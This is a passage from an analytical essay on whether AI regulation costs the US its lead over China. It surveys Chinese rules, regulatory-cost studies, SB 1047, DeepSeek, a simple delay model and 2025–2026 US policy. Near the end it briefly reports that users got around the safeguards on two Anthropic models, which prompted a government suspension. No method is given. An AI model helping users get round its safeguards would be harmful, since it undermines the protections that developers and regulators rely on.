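The weight of Chinese regulation has also varied over time. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods. Until early 2020, Beijing wanted to catch up and regulated AI very little. From 2020 to late 2022, confident in Chinese strengths such as face recognition, it cracked down on technology companies, stopping the payments firm Ant Group from selling shares to the public and fining Alibaba $2.8 billion. Chinese leaders then saw from ChatGPT that China had fallen behind, and they loosened the rules. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored their confidence and began a fourth period, with signs of tighter control.

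This history is awkward for both sides of the 2023 debate. When Schmidt said in 2021 that China was not busy stopping things because of regulation, the crackdown was well under way. Toner, Xiao and Ding argued both that China was far behind and that its rules were a serious impediment. If Singer and Sheehan are right, being behind tends to remove the impediment, because a government that believes it is behind will relax rules that get in its developers' way.

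Their theory rests on only a few periods, which they identified afterwards. They also note that until 2025 China's economy and its technological confidence rose and fell together, so it is hard to tell which influenced policy. Events since then fit the prediction of tighter control reasonably well. Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and that December the CAC published a draft on AI companions. Singer and Sheehan (2026) described the draft as a significant expansion beyond content control because it dealt with addiction and psychological harm.

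Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports that the final companion rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Providers must assess the safety of a service before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. These duties apply to one type of product, so a laboratory training a general model can largely ignore them. A proposal in the draft could have reached further because, as ChinAI pointed out, it would have required users' separate consent before a company trained models on their conversations. Existing standards let companies do so unless the user opts out.

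### What American and European rules cost

Toner, Xiao and Ding did not measure how much harm regulation does. Research on other technologies suggests the harm can be large. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. After the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half.

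Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021) found a smaller effect in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*. Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and firms just below that size were less likely to innovate, apparently because growth would bring them under the rules. The economists estimated that these laws lowered innovation across the French economy by roughly 5%, mostly in minor improvements.

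Neither result is easy to convert into months of delay for a frontier developer. Many app makers are tiny, so a fixed legal cost can close them down, while the same cost would barely affect a company that spends billions on computing. A fall in the number of apps or patents is also weak evidence about when the best model will appear. The studies do undercut any general claim that regulation has no drawbacks, and they suggest that small firms bear much of the burden, as Altman had warned the Senate.

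The evidence on large AI companies is mostly anecdotal. Wong and Fedasiuk report that Apple delayed live translation and other features in the European Union, and that Meta held back its Llama models there. They attribute both decisions to the Digital Markets Act, which is a competition law separate from the AI Act, and the companies had an interest in blaming it. Delaying a European launch also does not necessarily slow development, because engineers can work on the next model in the meantime.

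Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties such as documentation on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and it also requires risk assessments for the most powerful models. Neither law has made these developers wait for a licence before releasing a model. No one seems to have publicly measured yet how much either law has cost or delayed a frontier developer, so the fifth premise remains plausible for rules of this kind but unproven.

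China offers the closest thing to a direct test, because its developers have worked under binding rules that include approval before public release. They have still built models that trail the American leaders by only months. That makes it hard to argue that regulation seriously slows Chinese AI, as Toner, Xiao and Ding did, or that a country that regulates AI must lose its position in the field. But China's record can't show that stricter rules would be harmless, because its developers might have come closer to the American frontier without the existing rules, and Beijing softened the ones most likely to hold up research.

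## Replies from those who see China as a close competitor

Nobody who holds the close-competitor view seems to have published a direct rebuttal of the Foreign Affairs article. Zhang came nearest, but disputed only the claim that regulation holds Chinese developers back. The opposing case comes from people debating other issues, such as a California bill, a presidential order or chip sales. Events have mostly supported their view that the gap is small. But a gap of months does not by itself justify leaving AI unregulated in the US. The rules would also have to erase much of the American lead, and losing that lead would have to do serious harm.

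### The case for treating China as a close competitor

The investor Marc Andreessen published an essay on AI in June 2023, which Fortune (2023) covered. He dismissed four of five commonly cited risks, including human extinction and mass unemployment. He accepted the fifth, that AI would help criminals and hostile governments, but thought existing laws and defensive uses of AI could deal with it. The greatest risk, in his view, was that China would achieve "global AI dominance" and spread its methods of population control through telecoms networks, foreign loans and apps such as TikTok. He borrowed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose", and wanted American companies to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can".

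Andreessen gave no estimate of how close China was. His argument depends on defeat being so terrible that even a small chance of it justifies avoiding delay. The same reasoning would justify precautions against an unlikely AI catastrophe, but he ridiculed worries about one. He also wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, although Chinese developers can use whatever Americans release openly. Jacobs objected that Andreessen seemed to welcome government spending on AI defence while rejecting government rules, and that he stood to get richer if people took his advice.

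A year later, opponents of California's SB 1047 raised competition with China. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required safety protocols, outside audits and a means of shutdown for models that cost more than $100 million to train. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up", which made this "the worst time" for new burdens. The firm cited one newspaper article as evidence that Chinese companies were catching up. Most of the letter was about start-ups, which the firm expected the bill to cover as training costs rose, and about a duty to certify risks under penalty of perjury.

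If Chinese companies were catching up in August 2024, they were doing so while American developers faced almost no binding AI rules, so light regulation had not protected the American lead. Andreessen Horowitz could fairly answer that SB 1047 would have made the lead shrink faster, but the firm did not estimate how much the bill would have delayed American developers.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the same bill, California's SB 1047, on different grounds. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that a clear federal framework would help the US keep its advantage over China, so he used competition with China to argue for federal regulation instead of the state bill. Senator Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Some people with defence backgrounds also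 rejected the idea that the bill would weaken the country. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), from Wiener's office, lists endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's joint AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

DeepSeek's R1 gave the close-competitor view much better evidence. DeepSeek released the model on the day in January 2025 when President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Transformer recounts that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right, because Biden's order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 showed that the race was close, but not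 that the order had slowed anyone. OpenAI had released o1, which R1 nearly matched, while the order was in force.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, drew a different lesson from R1. It republished City Journal's *U.S. Companies Are Helping China Win the AI Race* (2025), which reported that most experts put China at most six to nine months behind, "if at all". The article attributed OpenAI's remaining lead to its much greater computing resources, and quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that bans on advanced chips, not money, were his company's problem. This evidence supports tighter export controls more directly than lighter safety rules.

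*Red Lines* (Remler 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the most detailed national-security case. Remler estimates that Chinese models are three to 12 months behind American ones but thinks policymakers pay too much attention to that figure. He argues that a Chinese model that can run a cyberattack on its own endangers Americans even if an American model is better. He therefore wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, and Congress to give CAISI $10–20 million a year for the work. He also calls for tighter export controls and limits on investment. He thinks European regulators discriminate against American firms while Chinese ones escape scrutiny.

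If Remler is right, both sides of the 2023 debate gave too much weight to the gap between American and Chinese models. Leaving American developers unregulated would not remove the danger from a capable Chinese model. A longer American lead would still help somewhat, since defenders could use the stronger American model to find and fix flaws before attackers had a model as good.

Small delays would matter most if AI offers what people in Washington call a decisive strategic advantage. According to Transformer, the belief spread there after ChatGPT that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual work) was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. A country even a few months behind might then never catch up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that China could surpass the US economically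 and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Yet Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he is also among the most outspoken advocates of slower AI development.

People who take Chinese competition seriously thus disagree about what to do:

| Who | Safety rules for American developers | Export controls and testing |
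|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Against | Proposed neither in his 2023 essay |
| OpenAI in 2024 | Against SB 1047, for federal rules | For a federal AI safety institute |
| David Sacks | Against Biden's order | Prefers Chinese AI to run on American chips |
| Dario Amodei | For slower development | For tighter controls |
| Daniel Remler | Critical of rules aimed at American firms | For tighter controls and rapid tests of Chinese models |

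### How much of the lead a delay would use up

An invented example shows why the kind of rule matters as much as the gap. Let L be the American lead in months, d a one-off delay to American developers, and s the share of that delay that passes on to Chinese developers because they copy American work. Then:

Remaining lead = L − (1 − s)d

Suppose that d is three months and s is 0.5, so the US loses 1.5 months of its lead. A 30-month lead, in the middle of the range that Chinese researchers gave Toner, Xiao and Ding, becomes 28.5 months, and a six-month lead becomes 4.5 months. The US loses 5% of the longer lead and 25% of the shorter one, but stays ahead of China in both cases.

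A lasting slowdown is more dangerous. If rules permanently made American developers 10% slower and did not slow Chinese developers at all, the US would lose a tenth of a month of its lead every month. A six-month lead would disappear in five years, and a 30-month lead in 25 years.

A fixed waiting period before release resembles the one-off delay. Each model might reach customers a month late, but the delays do not add up if work on the next model continues. Duties to publish a safety framework or report incidents would probably slow developers even less. A cap on training compute, or a licence required before each new training run, would resemble the lasting slowdown. If a licence review stopped all work for one month in every ten, developers would do nine months' work in ten. SB 1047 is harder to classify because most of its duties were of the less disruptive kind, but it would also have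 let California's attorney general ask a court to shut a model down.

The value of s depends on how Chinese developers build their models. Those who distill American models need access to a finished one, so a later American release delays them too. A company that relies on its own engineers would hardly be affected. Better safeguards against distillation could lengthen the American lead without delaying an American release.

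### Diffusion and the finish line

Whether a 4.5-month lead is enough depends on its purpose. Ding's argument about diffusion implies that the lead hardly matters for economic power. In his account of earlier industrial revolutions, technologies such as electricity raised productivity over decades, as many firms learned to use them. The countries that gained most were those that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, whether or not they had made the first breakthroughs. The US is ahead by about four to one in his count of universities with leading AI researchers, which is a rough measure of a country's capacity to train such engineers.

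Remler provides some evidence that China is adopting AI faster than one would expect from Ding's argument. More than 20 of China's centrally owned industrial companies began integrating R1 within weeks of its release, and early in 2026 the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a service popular with start-ups, were all Chinese. But a company can announce that it is using a model long before the model makes it more productive. Remler also describes a Chinese telescope system released in November 2025 that still ran on R1, which was then almost a year old, and infers that Chinese scientists are slow to adopt the newest tools.

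Diffusion matters less for military power, as Ding told senators, and it also matters less for cyberattacks. His argument is therefore a better reply to Andreessen's fears about economic dominance than to Remler.

Several writers also question whether the race has a finish line. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but disputes the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a permanent advantage, which would make maximum speed the only rational policy. In Foreign Affairs, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl writes that America's main advantage is its computing power, more than its models. A rule that delayed one model's release would leave that advantage intact. In *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, Hass (2026) argues that describing the competition as a race oversimplifies what the two countries want.

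China's own plans partly support this. Transformer reports that the government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The latest Five-Year Plan mentions general AI only as something to explore. But China could gain a decisive advantage without having planned for one if AI began to speed up AI research. The Chinese company MiniMax already claims that one of its models does 30% to 50% of the work of its own development.

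Anthropic described two futures for 2028, one in which the US has a commanding lead in AI and one in which China is level, and argued for keeping advanced chips from Chinese laboratories. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding replied that this argument assumes only the next two years matter, and pointed out that in January 2025 Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. A forecast that slips by a year or two may still be right about what is coming, but the slip weakens the case for treating any particular few months as decisive, and so the case for rejecting a rule because it would delay AI development by a few months.

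### Does it matter who benefits from the argument?

Critics of the race argument often point to the people who make it. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington that if you "attach the word China to anything", then "you can get it done". Andreessen described much the same thing with approval. According to Fortune (2023), he said in July 2023 that officials began to want American technology companies to succeed once he brought up China. OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan, in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

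Companies also cite the threat from China selectively. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in selling chips abroad, has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. Such self-interest is a good reason to distrust industry's unsupported claims about how much a rule would cost. But companies can be self-interested and still be right about the race, and CAISI's tests, which don't rely on any company's word, put China months behind.

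### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Toner, Xiao and Ding compared fears of Chinese AI with two Cold War scares. After the Soviet Union displayed new bombers in 1955, American analysts projected that it could have as many as 800 long-range bombers by about 1960, but it had fewer than 200. In 1958, analysts thought it might have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence agencies lowered their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25.

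The analysts had seen few actual weapons and were mostly forecasting what Soviet factories could build. Both scares ended when spy planes and satellites let them count the weapons. Tests of Chinese models are more like those counts than the forecasts because the testers run the actual model, so past exaggeration can't overturn their results. Americans have also underestimated rivals. In 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

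The comparison is more useful against claims that nobody can check. According to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that he was using the story as a sales pitch.

### American policy since 2025

The Trump administration at first accepted almost all of the race argument. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the statement that the US is in a race for global dominance in AI. The administration promised to remove regulatory barriers and discourage state AI laws. Remler notes that it also promised to test Chinese models and enforce export controls more strictly.

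Anthropic's Mythos model changed the policy. The company at first refused to release it publicly because it could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May 2026 on government review of such models, but withdrew it over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to the law firm Crowell's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, some in the industry wanted 14, and the order Trump signed on 2 June allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A source told Axios that Sacks, who had left the White House by then, secured the shorter period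 and kept the review voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

Under the order, the National Security Agency's director uses classified tests of cyber skills to decide which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", who may receive it before the public does. The order's section on these reviews states that it does not authorise compulsory licences or a requirement for approval before release. In the invented example, the reviews would cause a one-off delay of at most a month, leaving at least five months of a six-month lead.

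In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that users had got around their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both offline entirely for more than two weeks. This was the government's most disruptive intervention that summer, and it happened outside the review system, so avoiding compulsory review had not protected the company from a sudden government order.

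On 29 September, Trump signed what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' findings. SB 1047 would have required outside audits in California from January 2026. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

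The federal government has meanwhile resisted some binding state rules. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws in favour of a federal framework.

The US could also slow down without losing any of its lead if China agreed to slow down equally, which would make s equal to one. On 2 October, The Star reported that Trump had turned down calls to cooperate with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).
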